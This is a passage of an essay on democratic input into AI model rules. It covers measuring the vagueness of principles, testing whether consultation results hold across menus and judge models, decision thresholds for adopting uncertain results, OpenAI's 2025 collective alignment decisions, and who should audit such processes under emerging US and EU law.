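Asking for specific statements may not be enough. Habermolt is a public website on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. The agents write candidate statements and rank them, with instructions to "Rank vague statements LOW", and the Schulze method picks the winner. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) had two language models score the winning statements of ten deliberations on a scale from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a text that could come from a law), where 2 means a direction without specifics. The averages were 2.2 and 1.5. The researchers did not run the agents without the instruction, so the winners might have been even vaguer without it.

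A single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific did better, scoring 3.9 from the first judge and 2.9 from the second. Judging from the agents' point of view, the first judge preferred this model's statement to a plain summary for 26 per cent of the agents it gave a consistent verdict on, and the second did so for 87 per cent. The Habermolt winners got 62 and 93 per cent. Low and colleagues conclude that specificity and representativeness trade off, which the first judge's figures support strongly and the second's only slightly. All the evidence comes from models acting for people and judging other models.

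The same scores also make it hard to set a pass mark. If organisers required a 3, the specific statements would on average pass with one judge and fail with the other. The scale also rewards details such as deadlines and named institutions, which suit public policy better than chatbot behaviour. A principle such as "Never help someone track a former partner" is quite precise even without a deadline.

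He and colleagues offer a measure that fits AI rules better. They ask several interpreters whether a response complies with a rule and calculate the entropy of the answers:

D = −Σ P(y) × log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who give the answer y. With five interpreters and two possible answers, D is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. Organisers could reject any principle whose average D over a set of registered test conversations is too high. This would exclude some harmless principles, such as one asking the AI to be respectful. It would also accept a rule that all the interpreters misread in the same way, which is a real risk when developers train their models on similar data.

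Rejecting a vague rule has a precedent in US law, where courts can strike down a statute that is too unclear to guide behaviour. Striking down a vague criminal law frees people to do what it seemed to forbid, but users gain nothing when organisers reject a vague principle, because the model then follows the developer's default.

He et al. prefer to repair rules where possible. In their method, a model rewrites a rule until twelve simulated interpreters agree on its application more often. One interpreter reads only the text, for example, while another considers the rule's purpose. This makes verdicts significantly more consistent. But each rewrite selects a meaning that participants never voted on, so organisers would have to put the new text to a vote. The disagreement that the vague wording hid may then reappear.

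### Stability of the trained model's behaviour

Organisers could also ignore the wording and compare how models trained on lists from different menus behave. The charter experiment is a good argument for this, because the model's stated support for the charter was almost no help in predicting its choices. Apart from the cost of training, the main weakness is that vague lists can pass this test too. Suppose one menu leads to "choose the most worthwhile response" and another to "choose the most acceptable response". The same judge model would probably prefer similar responses under both, so the trained models would behave alike even though neither list gave the judge any guidance.

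Changing both the judge model and the menu would expose this. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains four models and measures how often each refuses a set of borderline requests.

| | Judge model A | Judge model B |
|---|---|---|
| List from the first menu | 30% | 55% |
| List from the second menu | 31% | 54% |

Changing the menu shifts the refusal rate by one point, while changing the judge model shifts it by 23 to 25 points. A stability check that varied only the menu would pass a result that depended almost entirely on the judge. Organisers should therefore vary the judge model as they would any other design choice, although this doubles the number of training runs and many principles with broad support would fail the check.

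A check that takes less compute, because it needs no training, works like the missing test of OpenAI's ranker without the Spec. Two judge models compare the same responses with and without the public's list. If the list neither makes them agree more often nor changes many of their choices, it adds little guidance, even if it would remain stable across many menus.

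## What to do with results that fail

Rejecting an unstable result also means choosing the rule that applies instead, because the model has to respond to users either way. When an election fails its audit, a full hand count determines the result, but when a public-input process fails its stability check, the model normally keeps following the developer's existing rule.

Suppose again that organisers can use 20 defensible menus to ask how a model should respond when a user wants its political opinion. The process produces a rule that allows the model to give one on 12 menus, and a rule that forbids it on the other 8. The organisers registered a threshold of 18 menus, so the permission fails. The developer's existing rule forbids opinions. Two other principles pass, one that the model should point out which facts are in dispute and one that it should give reasons for any opinion it states.

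### Six ways to respond

The organisers could discard the whole consultation. This protects users from every result that depended on the menu, but it throws away the two principles that passed, and participants get nothing for their time. The developer gains most, because all its rules stay in force. If it wanted that outcome, it could add a few divisive statements to the menus and call the process a failure when those statements did not pass.

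If the organisers keep only the principles that pass, participants get part of what they asked for, because the model starts to point out disputed facts but still withholds its opinion. However, the principle about giving reasons then has nothing to apply to, and some people may have supported one principle because they expected the others to be adopted too. This option also favours vague principles and lets the developer decide the disputed subjects. The developer could make a rule it dislikes fail by wording it more provocatively than necessary.

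Publishing the range of results is easy. Outsiders would learn that the permission passed on 12 of 20 menus and could look for a pattern, for example that all eight failures came from menus that mentioned elections. But the range doesn't determine how the model should answer the next user who asks for its opinion. A developer could also cite the 12 menus when it wanted to allow opinions and the 8 when it wanted to forbid them.

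Collecting more votes helps if the first check had too few voters. If the 12 and the 8 were both clear results, more votes would only confirm the split. The organisers could then turn to a deliberative assembly, which works like a Deliberative Poll but ends in a joint recommendation. Its members get time to think and a real say. But it costs far more per person, and whoever sets the agenda still shapes the options. Discussion often changed the winning option in the polls that List and colleagues studied, so an assembly might well reverse the earlier result, but that wouldn't show that another assembly would agree.

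A developer can also use further consultation as a respectable way to delay, since its own rule applies in the meantime. A developer that wants the new rule could repeat the check until the rule passes. If an unstable rule has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

Another possibility is to let each user choose whether the model gives political opinions. OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several defaults that reflect different value systems. User choice most helps people on the losing side of a vote. It works less well when the choice affects other people, such as when a user wants help manipulating a neighbour's vote. The developer must also build and test each version, and it still decides which setting applies to people who never choose one. It could also advertise the choice but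 make the setting hard to find.

Existing rules can restrict this option too. The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) did not let personalisation in OpenAI's own products override anything above the "guideline" level, the lowest in its hierarchy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives tone and style as examples of guidelines and places objectivity one level higher, where only an explicit instruction can override it. A stored preference for political opinions might therefore conflict with the Spec.

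Finally, the developer could adopt the permission provisionally and review it after perhaps six months. People who want opinions would benefit at once, and the organisers could study how users react to the rule. The drawback is that some users would get a rule that participants would have rejected under another menu. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind changes to the Spec, so part of the six months may pass before the model follows the rule. The arrangement is also open to abuse if the review date is allowed to slip. Organisers can prevent this by making the rule expire unless it passes a new check, though the developer's rule returns if it expires.

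### When a doubtful result is still worth adopting

Which option is best depends partly on how likely the result is to reflect a stable preference and how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the public has a stable preference for the rule. The alternative is that the result is an artefact, meaning that the organisers' design produced it and other defensible designs would not. Let a be the harm of adopting an artefact and b the harm of ignoring a real preference. Adopting the rule has an expected harm of (1 − p) × a, and rejecting it has an expected harm of p × b. Adoption is better when the first is smaller, which gives

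p > a / (a + b)

If a is three times b, the bar is 75 per cent. If the two harms are equal, it is 50 per cent.

A rule with stable support should pass on nearly all menus. Passing on 12 out of 20 is therefore evidence against a stable preference, provided that each menu had enough voters. The share of menus on which a rule passes is not p, so this result doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance that the preference is stable.

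How much a failure lowers p depends on the check. Suppose organisers start out thinking a rule is as likely as not to have stable support, and their check passes 80 per cent of rules with stable support and 5 per cent of artefacts. If the rule fails, p falls from 50 to 17 per cent. But a 5-point test with 500 people on each of two menus passes only 9 per cent of perfectly stable rules, so after a failure p is still just under 50 per cent. Organisers who treat the two failures alike would reject many rules only because their sample was too small.

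The bar also depends on how easily the developer can undo a mistake. In the next table, ignoring a real preference for a rule does 1 unit of harm a month, adopting a rule whose apparent support is an artefact does 3, and the next consultation is 12 months away. The last row covers a different kind of rule, an extra safeguard for suicidal users. Adopting that rule because of an artefact does only 1 unit of harm a month, but ignoring a real preference for it could lead to deaths.

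| Situation | a | b | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can undo the rule after 2 months | 6 | 12 | 33% |
| The rule stays in force for 12 months | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| It stays for 12 months and also does 72 units of lasting harm | 108 | 12 | 90% |
| Ignoring a wanted safeguard does 96 units of lasting harm | 12 | 108 | 10% |

If p is just under 50 per cent, the developer should adopt the rule in the first row but not the one in the second. A short trial lowers a, so provisional adoption is a reasonable response to failing a weak check. After a failure in the stronger check, p is 17 per cent and even a trial is not worthwhile.

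Developers can reverse some changes quickly. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. But such monitoring will not detect that a rule lacks public support, so a rule based on an artefact could stay in force until somebody consults the public again. Other changes are permanent, because a developer cannot recall a model whose weights people have downloaded, or rerun an election in which its model persuaded voters.

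A developer could justify almost any threshold by choosing the estimates of a and b after the vote. Organisers should register both estimates before the vote, with reasons, along with the threshold.

### OpenAI's decisions in 2025

In OpenAI's collective alignment study, researchers sorted public proposals into changes of principle and clarifications, where the proposal already fitted the Model Spec but the Spec's wording was unclear. Two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give the same three examples. OwnYourAI calls the first "one of the adopted changes", so there were probably others.

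| Proposal | Decision | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that a model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

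OpenAI added the promised clarification to the Spec. On 12 September 2025, it announced an update with several improvements based on the collective alignment process, and the October version contains the new sentence on political content almost exactly as OwnYourAI quotes it. That version still prohibits tailored persuasion through a root-level rule, which nobody can override in a conversation. OpenAI separately bans individualised or segmented campaign messages, even if a person reviews them before they are sent. Erotica remained prohibited in October 2025 outside contexts such as science, history and art, although OpenAI wrote that it was exploring how to allow it in age-appropriate settings.

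Two other passages in the October version match themes from the study. One is an example in which the model criticises conversion therapy as unscientific, and participants had disagreed with the Spec Ranker over criticism of pseudoscience. The other tells the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, and OpenAI's researchers had inferred that participants would want this. The release notes do not attribute either passage to the survey, and OpenAI was also working with mental health experts at the time, so the survey may not have prompted them.

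The changes may not be permanent. The October 2026 revision adjusted some defaults, and OpenAI did not mention the 2025 survey in its notice of the revision, as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

In its internal review, OpenAI weighed the public's preferences against product changes already under way, its safety policy, practical constraints and risks that the survey data could not show. It considered, for example, whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. These grounds are sensible, and they seem to me to justify rejecting the proposal on tailored persuasion. None of them was a stability check, so OpenAI did not know whether other prompts or responses would have produced the same preferences, either for the proposal it adopted or for the two it did not.

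A robustness check might have mattered most for erotica. A different menu could have included concerns that participants had not weighed, such as children's safety or emotional reliance on a model. If support had remained, OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to finish the safeguards quickly. If support had fallen sharply, the company could have dropped the proposal instead of deferring it.

The three decisions still roughly fit the decision rule. A clarification of wording does little harm if the result behind it turns out to be an artefact, and OpenAI can easily reverse it, so weak evidence is enough. Tailored persuasion could do lasting harm, so allowing it requires strong evidence. But in all three cases the existing policy was the fallback, and OpenAI had not tested whether that policy had stable support either.

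### How failure favours the developer

In the example, the developer's ban on political opinions won on 8 menus and the permission won on 12. Neither reached the threshold of 18, but the ban stays in force because it was there first. A stricter threshold makes this outcome more common because a public principle has to win on more menus to pass. A developer that wants to keep control can therefore ask for more rigour, which also makes it look responsible.

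OpenAI checks its own rules in other ways. Any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company lists "robustness" among its aims for the Spec, by which it means choosing examples without needless ambiguity. It also tests whether its models comply. *SpecEval* (2025), a study by outside researchers, tests compliance in 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with an average of 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution. Such tests measure whether a model follows the rules, not whether a second team of drafters would have written the same ones.

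The asymmetry also affects the decision rule, because a measures how much worse an artefact is than the rule it replaces. If the existing rule has no stable support either, switching may do little harm beyond the expense of retraining and some confusion among users. If a were a tenth of b, the bar would be 9 per cent, and a rule with a 17 per cent chance of stable support would pass. A developer that sets a high bar is therefore assuming that its own rule is better, and it should explain why.

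One remedy is for the organisers to put the developer's rule on every menu and hold both rules to the same threshold, which adds only one statement per menu. If neither rule passes, the developer can still choose one, but it has to defend the choice on its merits, because an unstable result doesn't entitle it to speak for the public.

The main objection is that safety rules cannot wait. A developer should not suspend its ban on instructions for biological weapons while organisers write 20 menus. A rule can also have justifications other than public support. A ban on hateful content, for example, protects minorities, who could lose the vote on every menu. And participants cannot easily judge risks that depend on confidential information or on what happens when millions of people use a model at once.

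This is a good reason to keep safety rules in force during testing, but not to exempt everything a developer calls a safety rule. In October 2025, the rules that OpenAI's users could not override included bans on biological weapons and on erotica, and OpenAI was already considering how to relax the ban on erotica. If a developer could exempt rules by calling them safety rules, it would have a reason to relabel its most disputed defaults.

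A better division would hold defaults, which users can override, to the same standard as public proposals. Hard rules would stay in force, but the developer would publish the harm each one prevents, the evidence that would change its mind and a date for review. If the public had voted against a hard rule, the developer would publish that result too. In the example, the ban on political opinions would count as a default, so after 8 passes out of 20 the developer could keep it only as its own choice.

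## Who should set the standard and who should check it

A developer that keeps its own rule whenever a public proposal fails has a reason to want public proposals to fail, and a robustness threshold gives it several ways to make that happen. Someone has to write the standard, including which menus are defensible and how wide the margin is. Someone also has to run the process, verify the result and whether the organisers followed their plan, and decide which rule applies if the result fails. OpenAI kept control of all four jobs in its 2025 study. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, describes such control as normal in the industry, where small groups inside companies set rules for AI behaviour that affect millions of people.

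### Six candidates for four jobs

| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Access to data | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None, since it has a stake in the result | Knows the model best | Complete | Weak |
| Industry body | From any one company, but not from interests the companies share | High | Good, if members share data | Weak |
| Standards organisation | Moderate, because companies often supply many of its experts | Strong on methods, slow on new technology | Little | Respect for its expertise, but no public mandate |
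| Regulator | From companies, though not from politics | Often short of specialists | Can demand data if a law allows it | Answers to an elected government |
| Accredited private auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Strong on records, less tested on consultations | Whatever a law or contract provides | Depends on who accredits it |
| Citizens' panel | High, if a lottery picks the members and the developer does not fund it | Needs briefing | Whatever the organisers show it | Strong, if it is representative |

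No candidate does well on all four criteria, so the best arrangement probably divides the jobs.

Writing the standard takes both technical and political judgement. Suppose the standard requires a rule to pass on 18 of 20 registered menus. Statisticians can work out how often an unstable rule would pass, but they have no special authority to say how often a developer may wrongly claim to speak for the public. A citizens' panel could set that limit and decide which topics are high-stakes. Developers should help list the design choices that matter, because they know which ones change a model's behaviour. They should not make the final decision, since each would prefer a standard its own process already meets.

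The ICH, which wrote the drug-trial rules on estimands, offers a workable model. Experts from regulators and the drug industry draft a guideline together, regulators put the draft out for comment, and only the regulators adopt the final text, so companies contribute their knowledge without voting on the result. But patients' organisations are not members, so copying the ICH would leave out the public whose views are at issue. The process is also slow. The addendum on estimands took about five years from concept paper to adoption, and several generations of AI models could be released and replaced in that time. Copying the procedure also would not give anyone the power to enforce the standard. Drug companies follow ICH guidelines because regulators can refuse to approve a drug, but no authority can refuse to approve a claim about public input.

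Running the process is the job a developer can most safely keep. County officials in Colorado run elections whose results affect them, and voters can still trust the count because other people can check the paper ballots. A developer could likewise run its own consultation if it saved the votes, the rejected statements and the generator's outputs for others to check. But it should not write every menu. If a privacy group, a trade union and a rival company each wrote some of the 20 menus, agreement between the results would be much harder to dismiss.

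Academic statisticians developed the method for Colorado's election audits, the state sets the risk limit, and the two parties' boards read the ballots. The board members don't have to be neutral, because each side watches the other. A consultation could copy this by having two moderators with opposing interests review the same sample of removed statements. An accredited auditor is well suited to checking the records, such as whether the published list follows from the votes and whether the organisers reported every registered menu, but has no better claim than anyone else to decide whether the menus were fair.

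Acting on a failure needs the most independence, because a failure normally favors the developer's own rule. An auditor should not do it, since a client could replace an auditor whose decisions cost it money. A regulator could start with a mild penalty, such as forbidding the developer to say that the public chose the rule, which would not suspend any safety rule. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can already act against deceptive claims, but it would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers. Choosing a rule to replace a failed default is harder, and it suits a citizens' panel better than a regulator because it is mostly a choice between values.

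### What current rules cover

As of December 2026, none of the main American or European measures on outside checks of AI developers requires a public-input process to be stable.

| Measure | Outside check | Does it cover public-input processes? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Auditors that the state designates; voluntary for developers | No. It concerns AI risks and compliance with state law |
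| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors, from 2029 | No. It covers only audits of compliance with state law |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit, from 2028 | No. It concerns catastrophic risk |
| White House accord | An external auditor; voluntary | Not among the terms reported |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Indirectly, through documents on how a developer trained its model |

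California's governor signed both of the state's laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The state will therefore accredit the auditors but leave them to write much of the standard.

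Legislators had considered stronger versions. According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies chosen by the Attorney General would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. A later draft would have created a public commission of industry experts, academics and officials. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have written minimum standards based on existing law and advanced standards that reflected best practice. The final law has no commission and no presumption. Courts may consider an audit but do not have to accept its conclusion, and developers do not have to obtain one.

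CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the second law, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell a "covered AI audit", an audit of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not assess their own work, and they must report what they did not examine and what evidence they could not get. Both rules would be useful for consultations. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law does not generally require the company to publish it. Because no California law requires a developer to test the stability of public input, an audit of such a test would not be a covered audit, and anyone could sell a developer a robustness certificate without registering.

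Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks each year whether the developer has met its duties under the Act and whether its internal controls work (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The official summary also mentions rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). A standard for public input would also need annual audits, fines, access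 for auditors and published results, but the Act's duties concern catastrophic risks, safety incidents and whistleblower protection.

At the federal level, companies have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes the accord, which is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A separate federal framework for reviewing the most advanced AI systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June, was still unpublished in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. The same would apply to a robustness threshold, because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer met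 a standard they have not read.

The EU's rules come closest. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their main design choices in training, and the reasons and assumptions behind them, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. For the most capable models, the voluntary code of practice also calls for a description of the principles the model should follow and their order of priority. A developer that trained a model on a public constitution might therefore have to describe the constitution and say why it used one. It would not have to show that the principles would have been the same if the public had been given a different menu of options. The AI Office could probably ask for more detail, but it has no standard for judging the answer.

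### Proposals aimed at public input

The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and co-authors published in 2025, is a scale for how democratic a decision about AI is. Bachmann and colleagues describe it as running from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. Both company studies would probably rank low, because the company kept the final decision. A high rank would not make a result stable. If a developer promised to adopt whichever rule won, and the winner depended on which options were offered, participants would have real power over an arbitrary choice. A standard could require more stability the more binding a result is, since nobody would review a binding result afterwards. Bachmann and colleagues hope that their formal approach will lead to audit metrics, but they leave the design of institutions to others.

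The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021) divide the evaluation of citizens' assemblies and similar bodies into three parts: how the organisers designed the process, how the deliberation went, and what influence the recommendations had. They also favour evaluators who are independent of the organisers. An evaluator who followed them could detect a slanted question or a one-sided briefing, which would help test whether a menu is defensible. But evaluating one assembly cannot show what a second assembly would have recommended from a different agenda.

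*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 members chosen by lottery, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would check submissions for risks and evaluate how models trained on each constitution behave. Developers could decline to adopt any of the three, but would then be ineligible for federal contracts that require one.

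This proposal gives the public more power than either company study did, and it separates the jobs fairly well. But people with an interest in the result would still decide the options. AI companies have staff to write constitutions, and an organised campaign can collect 100,000 signatures much more easily than a group of neighbours can. CAISI would not choose constitutions, but it would partly control the options by screening the candidates. Choosing three constitutions instead of one limits the damage from a single arbitrary choice.

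Chance could also affect the choices of a 100-member council. Suppose 55 per cent of the public would prefer constitution A to constitution B after the same briefing, and the two compete for the third place. If members vote like independent random draws from the public, A would win a majority on about 82 per cent of councils, so nearly one council in five would not choose it. Frazier's later councils could correct some of these errors after two years by amending or replacing the selection. A quicker check would be to brief a second council, drawn from a separately assembled pool, at the same time and compare the results before any contract depended on them.

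*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, responds to promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and governments will slow AI development only if they trust their rivals to do the same, and that evaluators cannot create this trust when a company engages them and sets the risk thresholds. They call for a global citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Their argument also applies to a stability check. A developer could hire an honest auditor and still choose a margin so wide that everything passes, so the auditor's independence is worth little unless someone other than the developer writes the standard.

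Noema's earlier essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes an ideal process with in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly and perhaps local referendums. It also warns that there may not be time. If national organisers wrote their own agendas, the process would include a stability check with little extra work, because a principle that emerged in most countries would have held up under many agendas. Agreement between countries would show little about the agenda's influence if they all used the same one. Differences between countries could reflect real differences of opinion as well as different agendas, so at least a few countries would have to try two agendas.

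The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI & Democracy Foundation. In September 2026 the campaign held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Its three published goals concern global dialogue, local decisions and learning from people's experience of AI, and none is about the stability of results. The toolkit could still help if it included steps for saving rejected proposals and recording who wrote the agenda. These steps would take a small group very little effort and would let others examine the result later.

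### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Both Californian laws let auditors take money from the companies they assess. Under SB 813, payment must be at market rates and cannot depend on the findings. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the final text does not. Paying auditors the same amount whatever they find removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has one.

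Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that the worry is justified and that there is a remedy. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

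A state could do the same with its registry of AI auditors by assigning them at random and paying them from a fund that developers finance. This would work best for records, because a second auditor can recount the votes just as a second inspector can repeat a measurement. It would help less with judgements about whether a menu was defensible, because two honest auditors can disagree.

The California Chamber of Commerce raised a different objection to AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told legislators that the bill was premature because AI auditing has no objective standards, and that a registry without them would lead to poor audits and distrust. This is a strong objection to having auditors certify that a consultation was fair, but a weaker one to having them check whether a developer followed its registered plan, since they can compare two documents. Auditors could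 start with that check and take on harder questions when a standard exists.

### Standards that only large companies can meet

A demanding standard could make public input affordable only for the largest developers. Suppose a developer pays each participant $20 and wants to compare two menus with a 5-point margin. If each person votes on one statement in seven, as in 2023, the developer needs about 19,300 people, which would cost about $386,000. That is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, but almost a fifth for a start-up that makes $2 million, which would probably stop consulting the public.

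Large companies may also have more influence on the rules. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency need only consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate".

The simplest reply is to make the requirement depend on the claim, so that a start-up reporting only its participants' votes on one list needs just an honest count. Revenue thresholds like the one in Illinois can also exempt small companies from compulsory audits. A public body could also run one large consultation, test its stability and let any developer use the principles that passed. Frazier's council would share costs this way. But many companies would then depend on the same principles, so a mistake in them would affect more of those companies.

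### Experts who overrule the public

Technical arguments can defeat a rule long after the public has voted for it, and participants may be unable to judge those arguments. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes that the public set values and priorities while experts work out how to implement them. Rose, a former Meta employee, cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, as proof that independent expert bodies can settle questions that companies handle badly. The board is a good example of independence, but its members are experts who were not chosen by public lottery.

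Decisions about values are also hard to separate from decisions about implementation. The 2023 chatbot's limits were a sound technical reason to drop the statement about reporting illegal activity, but dropping it for a more capable model would be a choice about values. The width of a margin determines how much change in public opinion a developer may ignore, so setting it involves values even though it looks like a technical decision.

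Organisers could require anyone who rejects a popular rule on technical grounds to state exactly what the model cannot do or what harm the rule would cause. An outside specialist would test the claim, and the objection would lapse once the model could follow the rule. If the specialist upheld the objection, participants would lose nothing they could have had. If not, the citizens' panel would decide.

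Some dangers are too urgent to wait for the panel's decision. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency to set the limits within which officials may act, and could review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. A developer could then suspend a popular rule at once if the suspension fell within those limits, for example because users had found a way to extract instructions for a weapon. The panel would later decide whether the reason justified keeping the rule suspended.
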